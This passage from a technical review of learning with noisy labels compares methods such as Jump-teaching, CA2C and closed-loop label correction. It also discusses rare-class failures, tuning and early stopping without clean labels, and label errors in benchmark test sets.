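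Jump-teaching, published in 2026, uses a single network. Ji and colleagues found that one network's selections differ more between epochs than the selections of two networks trained side by side differ from each other. Their method therefore trains the network on the examples it selected an epoch earlier, so a wrong choice cannot affect the very next step. Instead of ranking examples by loss, it tests each one separately. A small extra output layer predicts a code of several bits for each class, and the method accepts a label if the errors are nearly equal across the bits. It also accepts any label that matches the network's prediction, and it does not need to be given the noise rate.

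Jump-teaching processed 4,070 images per second, almost as many as plain training. On CIFAR-10 at 80% symmetric noise it reached 84.1% accuracy, while Co-teaching reached 28.1% and plain training 27.3%. But that comparison omits DivideMix, which Ji and colleagues list elsewhere in the paper at 92.9%. On CIFAR-100 at 80% noise, Jump-teaching reached 40.0% and DivideMix 59.6%. Jump-teaching thus saves computation but is less accurate than DivideMix in these tests. When Ji and colleagues added the delayed selection to a one-network version of DivideMix, accuracy rose from 73.2% to 79.3% on CIFAR-10 at 90% noise, but changed by a percentage point or less in most other settings.

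*CA2C* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) keeps two networks but trains them differently. Each learns from the other's predictions. One learns that the image belongs to one of its two most likely classes, and the other learns which classes the image does not belong to. After the warm-up, neither trains directly on the given label. The table compares CA2C with older methods on CIFAR-100 with artificial noise and on three sets of web images of aircraft, birds and cars.

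| Method | CIFAR-100, symmetric 20% | CIFAR-100, symmetric 80% | CIFAR-100, class-dependent 40% | Three web sets, average | Food-101N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 35.1 | 4.4 | 27.3 | 61.9 | 84.5 |
| Co-teaching | 43.7 | 15.2 | 28.4 | 80.4 | 61.9 |
| DivideMix | 57.8 | 29.0 | 43.8 | 80.4 | 85.9 |
| CA2C | 68.6 | 41.0 | 65.6 | 86.4 | 86.8 |

DivideMix scored 57.8% on CIFAR-100 at 20% noise here and 77.3% in its own paper, partly because the experiments here used a seven-layer network. On Food-101N, where about a fifth of the labels are wrong, the newest method scored only 2.3 points above plain training, and Co-teaching scored more than 22 points below it. Co-teaching's results vary greatly between studies, but the 78.9% that Ji and colleagues report for it on Food-101N is also below plain training. CA2C can be used without knowing the noise rate, though Sheng and colleagues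 still had to choose the number of candidate classes and the balance between two loss terms.

The 2026 method of Sun and colleagues sorts examples into three groups, since a high loss can come from a hard example, a wrong label or an image that fits none of the classes. It accepts a label if the network's prediction for the image, or its predictions for similar images, agree closely enough with that label, using a separate threshold for each class. If the predictions for two altered copies of an image differ strongly, the method treats the image as belonging to no known class and uses it only to teach the network which classes the image does not belong to.

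### Closed-loop label correction

A small trusted set can show whether relabelling is doing harm. Lin, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels*, also use one to train the model that corrects the labels. Trusted examples have only correct labels, so this model has no pairs of noisy and true labels to learn from. Like Kye and colleagues, they add a second output layer that predicts the noisy labels, but they use it to simulate a noisy label for each trusted example. A small two-layer network then learns to predict the true label from the simulated label and the image's features. The classifier trains on the corrected labels this network produces for the noisy training set. After a warm-up of 40 epochs, the cycle repeats every five epochs.

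To limit how much its mistakes feed back into training, the method uses a weighted average of the original label and all corrections so far as the new label. It chooses the weights that best fit a held-out fifth of the trusted set. With perfect weights, the average could never be worse than its best component, because that component could receive all the weight. With only 1,000 trusted images for CIFAR-100 and 60% symmetric noise, accuracy was 43.5% with the average and 21.5% when the classifier trained only on the latest corrections. With 5,000 trusted images the difference shrank to 3.6 points, and for instance-dependent noise at the same rate it disappeared.

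The gains were largest for instance-dependent noise. With 40% noise on CIFAR-10, the method's final accuracy was 91.1%, while cross-entropy peaked at 82.7% and then fell to 54.5%. On Clothing1M, the method reached 80.2%, or 78.2% with a tenth of the trusted labels. An epoch took 0.55 hours, compared with three or more for two competing methods based on meta-learning.

Lin and colleagues describe these results as state of the art, but their comparison leaves out methods that select examples because, they say, such methods need a lot of clean data. DivideMix trains without any, and its published accuracy of 96.1% on CIFAR-10 at 20% symmetric noise is well above their 92.5%, although the networks and training lengths differ. The Clothing1M result is also no better than the 80.4% that Patrini and colleagues reached in 2016 by fine-tuning on the checked labels. The method's advantages are therefore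 its speed and its resistance to noise that varies with the image.

### Rare classes and frozen features

Selection methods can fail badly when some classes are rare. Li and Wang compared eight methods on frozen features, running each five times. One was a linear classifier trained to recognise skin lesions. The skin data set, ISIC2019, has 25,331 images in classes of very unequal size. A second set, BloodMNIST, has 17,092 images of eight types of blood cell, and its largest class is about five times the size of its smallest. The class-dependent noise changes labels to those of medically similar classes.

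Li and Wang first measured how well the loss separates correct from wrong labels on the skin images, using a two-layer classifier on DINOv2 features. The loss distributions for correct and wrong labels overlapped by 53.2% at 20% symmetric noise, 60.7% at 40%, and 61.0% at 40% class-dependent noise. They contrast this with the 20% to 30% overlap reported in earlier work when part of the image network is trainable.

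Li and Wang conclude that the small-loss criterion fundamentally fails on frozen features, but their data do not support so strong a claim. Even with a 61% overlap between the losses of correct and wrong labels, the best cut-off would sort about 70% of examples correctly if the two kinds were equally common. They also tested a criterion that accepts a label if a simple classifier predicts it. When each criterion selected about 40% of the images at 40% symmetric noise, 95.2% of the labels chosen by loss were correct, compared with 82.2% of those chosen by agreement. Under class-dependent noise the figures were 82.2% and 79.2%, so the advantage of loss shrank from 13 percentage points to 3. When about 60% of the images were selected by loss, matching the true share of correct labels, only 68.4% of their labels were correct, little better than the 60% or so expected from random selection.

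The table shows balanced accuracy on the skin images, in percent. The agreement cascade is Li and Wang's adaptation of an earlier method. It trains a linear classifier on all the data, a second classifier on the examples where the first one's prediction matches the label, and a third on those where the second one's prediction also matches.

| Method | Original labels | Symmetric 20% | Symmetric 40% | Class-dependent 20% | Class-dependent 40% |
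|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 68.4 | 53.9 | 45.4 | 61.2 | 53.6 |
| Linear classifier | 62.2 | 47.2 | 40.9 | 57.4 | 48.1 |
| Label smoothing | 69.3 | 54.2 | 46.3 | 62.0 | 55.1 |
| Co-teaching | 63.2 | 59.2 | 50.5 | 46.8 | 35.1 |
| DivideMix | 62.1 | 56.5 | 49.7 | 58.2 | 52.1 |
| Agreement cascade | 66.0 | 58.4 | 51.9 | 61.7 | 56.7 |
| Self-paced oversampling | 67.7 | 53.2 | 46.1 | 60.0 | 53.0 |
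| Early-learning regularisation | 63.4 | 58.0 | 55.6 | 58.7 | 53.3 |

The best method depended on the noise. Early-learning regularisation beat the cascade by 3.7 points at 40% symmetric noise, but the cascade was 3.4 points better at 40% class-dependent noise. Both differences were statistically significant. With the original labels, six of the seven alternatives did worse than plain training, so a developer whose labels contain little noise could lose accuracy by using one.

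Co-teaching under class-dependent noise was the most serious failure. At 40% noise, its balanced accuracy was 35.1%, 18.5 points below plain training. It recognised 82.5% of ordinary moles and 83.9% of basal cell carcinomas, but no cases of three rarer classes, one of them malignant (squamous cell carcinoma). Its overall accuracy was still 68.1%, so a developer looking only at that figure would have missed the problem.

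Rare examples have high losses even when their labels are correct, because a network trains on few of them and learns them late. In a random batch of 128 skin images, the rarest class appears about once. Co-teaching ranks the whole batch together, so it can drop that image every time and still keep the required share of the batch. The network then hardly trains on the class, so the loss on that class stays high and the next selection excludes it again. Class-dependent noise makes this worse by giving many rare-class examples the label of a similar class. Co-teaching can also drop unusual examples of common classes, but enough typical examples remain for the network to learn those classes.

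Two further experiments support this explanation. On the blood cells, where the classes are more balanced, Co-teaching reached 94.1% with the same kind and rate of noise, compared with 82.3% for plain training. On the skin images, it fell to between 31.5% and 35.1% with all three sets of pretrained features that Li and Wang tried.

Gui and colleagues recommend selecting a share of the examples with each label separately. This should stop a class from vanishing, though Li and Wang did not test it. It would help less where most images given a rare label are mislabelled, as happens with these skin images under 40% symmetric noise. Li and Wang also used only artificial noise and gave Co-teaching roughly the right noise rate, which a hospital would have to estimate.

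## Tuning and checking the result without clean labels

Most defences have settings, such as the strength of a loss term or the epoch at which to stop. A developer normally picks the values that give the highest accuracy on a held-out validation set. But if nobody has checked the labels, the validation set contains the same kinds of errors as the training data. Pickler and colleagues point out that a noisy validation set is usually the only one available, because making a clean one takes manual work. Whether a developer can use it to pick the right classifier depends on the kind of noise.

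### What noisy accuracy measures

Suppose a classifier has clean accuracy a, and symmetric noise has made a share η of the held-out labels wrong. A prediction can match its label in two ways. Either the prediction is right and the label is correct, which has probability a(1 − η), or the prediction is wrong and the label happens to show the same wrong class, which has probability (1 − a)η/(K − 1). Adding these gives

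noisy accuracy = a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η/(K − 1)

Each extra point of clean accuracy therefore adds 1 − ηK/(K − 1) points of noisy accuracy, the same factor by which symmetric noise shrinks the top class's lead. Below the noise threshold, the better classifier also has the higher expected noisy accuracy. With ten classes and 40% noise, clean accuracies of 90% and 80% become noisy accuracies of 54.4% and 48.9%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5.6.

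A smaller gap takes more data to detect. Suppose a developer wants to tell a classifier with 90% clean accuracy from one with 88%, and needs the difference to be twice its standard error. If each classifier has its own test sample, this takes about 2,000 clean images per classifier, or 16,000 with 40% noise. Testing both on the same images takes far fewer, because images on which they agree don't affect the measured difference. If exactly one of them is right on 8% of the images and they agree on the rest, about 800 clean images are enough, or 1,700 with 40% noise.

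Solving the formula for a gives an estimate of clean accuracy, but the estimate is sensitive to the assumed noise rate. A developer who measured 54.4% accuracy on noisy labels and assumed 35% noise instead of 40% would estimate clean accuracy at 83% instead of 90%.

### When the worse classifier scores higher

*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves a weaker guarantee for class-dependent noise. If the correct label is still the most common label in every class, a perfect classifier has the highest possible noisy accuracy, 1 − η. The paper concludes that a noisy validation set is reliable for choosing models. But tuning compares imperfect classifiers, and the theorem does not show that the one with higher noisy accuracy is also more accurate on clean labels.

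Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, 40% of cats carry the label "dog", and every dog has the right label. Two classifiers then compare as follows:

| Classifier | Right on cats | Right on dogs | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| B | 60% | 100% | 80% | 76% |

B, the worse classifier, has the higher noisy accuracy. Calling a cat a dog lowers the chance that the prediction matches the label only from 60% to 40%, while calling a dog a cat lowers it from 100% to 0%. A mistake on a dog therefore lowers noisy accuracy five times as much, on average, as a mistake on a cat. A larger validation set would only make the developer more certain of the wrong choice.

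If the errors depend only on the class and the developer knows the transition matrix T, noisy labels can still be used to rank classifiers correctly. In this example, only cats are labelled "cat", and 60% of them keep that label. For classifier A, 30% of the data has both the label and the prediction "cat", so cats that A classifies correctly make up 0.30/0.6 = 50% of the data. Half the data are cats, so A gets every cat right, and the 40% of the data that it calls "dog" must all be dogs. A's accuracy is therefore 50% + 40% = 90%, and the same steps give 80% for B. Any error in an estimated T carries over into these accuracies.

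Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, found that noisy and true labels ranked two classifiers in opposite orders on CIFAR-10 images with 40% instance-dependent noise. A network pretrained without labels scored 46.5% on the noisy validation labels and Co-teaching scored 45.9%, but on the true labels Co-teaching led by 69.9% to 65.8%. Chance may explain the reversed order on the noisy labels, since the gap was only 0.6 points. Under symmetric noise, however, Co-teaching's 4.1-point lead on the true labels should have appeared as a lead of about 2.3 points on the noisy ones.

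### A small clean set

The safest remedy is to have someone careful relabel a random part of the held-out data. Fifty cats and fifty dogs would be enough to expose the reversal above, because B would get about 20 of the cats wrong. With ten classes, relabelling 50 images of each would give an overall accuracy near 90% to within about 2.7 points.

The developer should also check recall for each class, which is the share of that class's examples that the classifier gets right, because overall accuracy can hide a class that the classifier never predicts. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, tested ten methods on seven sets of medical images. In one set, DRTiD, community health workers had graded retinal photographs for diabetic damage, and an expert consensus supplied the true grades. A method called DISC, which selects and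 relabels examples, reached 45.2% accuracy, close to the 46.4% of plain training, but its recall was near zero for four of the five grades.

*Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) studied text tasks whose training labels came from rules, such as lists of keywords. Using more clean examples to choose settings improved accuracy up to about 30 per class and usually helped little after that. But training on the clean examples was often a better use of them. With ten or more per class, fine-tuning a language model on them alone beat one of the best specialised methods for learning from rule-based labels on most tasks.

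Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, replied that those tasks were too easy. On two harder ones, with 77 and 31 classes, training on clean examples alone needed more than 1,000 of them to match methods that also used the rule-based labels. The difference between the two results is smaller than it looks, because 1,000 examples spread over 77 classes is only about 13 per class.

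Clean examples used for training or tuning cannot also give a fair final score, so the developer should set some aside for that purpose.

### Stopping without clean labels

The simplest rule is to stop training when accuracy on noisy held-out data peaks, and it often works. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images in nine classes, Ma and colleagues redrew half the labels at random. Plain training peaked at 93.8% clean accuracy and ended at 52.3%. Stopping at the peak of noisy validation accuracy gave 93.0% clean accuracy.

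The lower bound on the training loss, described earlier, needs no held-out data but does need the noise rate. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, propose a rule, Label Wave, that needs neither:

1. After each epoch, count the training examples whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch.
2. Average this count over the last few epochs.
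3. Stop once the average has gone several epochs without a new low, and return to the network saved at the lowest point.

The count falls while the network learns patterns that many examples share. It rises when the network starts to fit wrong labels, because fitting them disturbs its predictions for other examples. It then falls again as the network memorises the whole set, so the rule has to use the first minimum.

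On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, plain cross-entropy reached 81.6% accuracy when Label Wave was used to choose the epoch, compared with 81.8% at the best epoch. Holding out 5% of the training data to choose the epoch gave 80.3%, and holding out 30% gave 77.4%. Across seven training methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Label Wave beat the 5% hold-out by 0.2 to 2.0 points. Part of this gain comes from training on all the data, which a developer could also do by finding the best epoch with a hold-out and then retraining on the full set.

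In two of the many settings Yuan and colleagues tested, they report higher accuracy for Label Wave than for the best epoch. That is impossible within the same runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

The rule fails when noise is very low or when strong regularisation keeps the number of changed predictions from rising, though early stopping may then be unnecessary. A falling learning rate probably also interferes with the rule, since smaller steps change fewer predictions whatever the network is learning. The basic experiments used a constant rate.

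### How evaluation practices inflate results

Many papers report the highest clean test accuracy reached during training. Ma and colleagues measured how much this matters by recording three figures for every method: the peak, the clean accuracy at the epoch with the best noisy validation accuracy, and the average over the last epochs. The table gives them in that order, in percent.

| Method | Tissue images, 50% instance-dependent noise | Retina photographs, health workers' labels |
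|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 76.6 / 76.3 / 56.5 | 61.5 / 59.4 / 46.4 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 90.4 / 90.4 / 56.2 | 58.9 / 55.1 / 56.0 |
| VolMinNet | 77.2 / 72.2 / 54.0 | 59.5 / 47.7 / 47.5 |
| Co-teaching | 91.9 / 89.6 / 86.5 | 48.2 / 36.9 / 38.3 |
| DivideMix | 92.3 / 88.4 / 82.4 | 53.6 / 52.7 / 41.1 |

Averaged over plain training and all ten methods, peak accuracy was 3.7 points higher than accuracy with noisy validation on the tissue images, and 4.5 points higher on the retina photographs. The best method also depended on the measure. On the tissue images, DivideMix had the highest peak accuracy, symmetric cross-entropy had the highest accuracy with noisy validation, and Co-teaching had the highest final accuracy. On the retina photographs, plain training beat all ten methods on peak accuracy and on accuracy with noisy validation, but four of them beat it on final accuracy.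 Accuracy with noisy validation is the closest to what a developer would get. Final accuracy, which Ma and colleagues use for their overall ranking, penalises methods that only need to stop earlier.

Co-teaching's win also depended on knowing the noise rate. Ma and colleagues gave the true rate to all four methods that keep a fixed share of low-loss examples, but a developer would have to estimate it.

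Tuning on clean data can inflate results even more. When Zhu, Shen and colleagues chose settings using clean validation examples, all five methods they tested were more accurate than the rules used to label the training data. When the same rules labelled the validation set, the methods barely beat the rules and did no better than with randomly chosen settings. A model that copies every mistake the rules make agrees perfectly with such a validation set, so tuning on it favours models that copy those mistakes. *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023) reports that most methods did better when clean labels were used to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

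Comparisons can also be unfair to the older methods. *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) criticises training every loss function with the same learning rate and weight decay, since losses with smaller gradients may need a higher learning rate. In *Drainage*, Taha, Montavon and Körber (2025) tuned their own loss at 40% class-dependent noise and reused those settings for the other kinds of noise, but they used published settings for the older losses. On Clothing1M they used 14,000 clean images for validation, which few developers would have.

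### Wrong labels in benchmark test sets

Even "clean" test sets contain errors. Northcutt and colleagues (2021) estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. The estimated rate was 0.15% for MNIST, 0.54% for CIFAR-10, 5.85% for CIFAR-100 and 10.12% for QuickDraw, a set of doodles. A perfect classifier would therefore score only about 94% on CIFAR-100.

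These figures are lower bounds because they leave out the errors that confident learning missed. When experts reviewed a sample of the unflagged ImageNet validation images, they rejected 16% of the labels, which raised the estimated error rate from about 6% to nearly 20%. Many of the images with rejected labels showed several classes. The experts chose the suggested alternative over the original label for only 3.2% of the unflagged images.

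Correcting the labels left the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged, but the order changed greatly on the images whose labels the workers had corrected. On these images, NASNet, a large network, fell from first on the original labels to 29th on the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a small network, rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks are better at learning the annotators' systematic errors.

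The way they built this set probably explains part of the reversal. A ResNet-50 suggested the corrections, and the set contains only images for which the workers accepted them, so it favours networks that resemble ResNet-50. ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th to second.

Northcutt and colleagues then imitated noisier data by removing correctly labelled images at random from the corrected test set. ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 once the originally mislabelled images made up 9% of the set, up from 2.9%. The researchers recommend spending enough of the annotation budget on the test set to make its labels reliable, even if that means lower-quality training labels.

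### Signs of trouble during training

When a method selects or relabels examples, the developer can monitor those decisions as well as accuracy. Song and colleagues describe three measures: the share of selected examples whose labels are correct, the share of correctly labelled examples that the method selects, and the share of relabelled examples that get a wrong label. The developer can estimate all three by hand-checking a small random sample of the training data.

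Several of the other warning signs in the table compare accuracy with 1 − η. This is the highest accuracy a classifier can reach on new data with noisy labels when label errors depend only on the class and the correct label is the most common one for every class.

| Sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy rises well above 1 − η, but noisy held-out accuracy does not | The network is memorising wrong labels | Compare an earlier saved copy with the current network on the clean set |
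| Noisy held-out accuracy also rises above 1 − η | The errors follow a pattern that the network has learned, or the estimate of η is too high | Relabel a random sample of held-out examples where the prediction matches the label |
| Training accuracy stays far below 1 − η | The loss is too weak for the number of classes, or the method discards too much data | Run plain cross-entropy for a few epochs and compare noisy held-out accuracy |
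| The number of changed predictions falls, then rises | The network has started to fit wrong labels, or the learning rate is too high | Repeat the run with a lower learning rate and see whether the rise remains |
| The network almost never predicts a certain class, or the method selects few of its examples | The method is treating a rare class as noise | Measure recall for that class on the clean set |
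| Predictions shift from one class to a similar one | Annotators often confuse the two classes in one direction | Relabel about 50 examples of each class and compare the error rates |
| The best setting changes when training starts from different random weights | The differences between settings are due to chance | Repeat each setting several times and compare the averages |
| Noisy and clean accuracy favour different settings | The errors are uneven across classes or images, or the clean set is too small | Relabel more held-out examples, then choose by clean accuracy |
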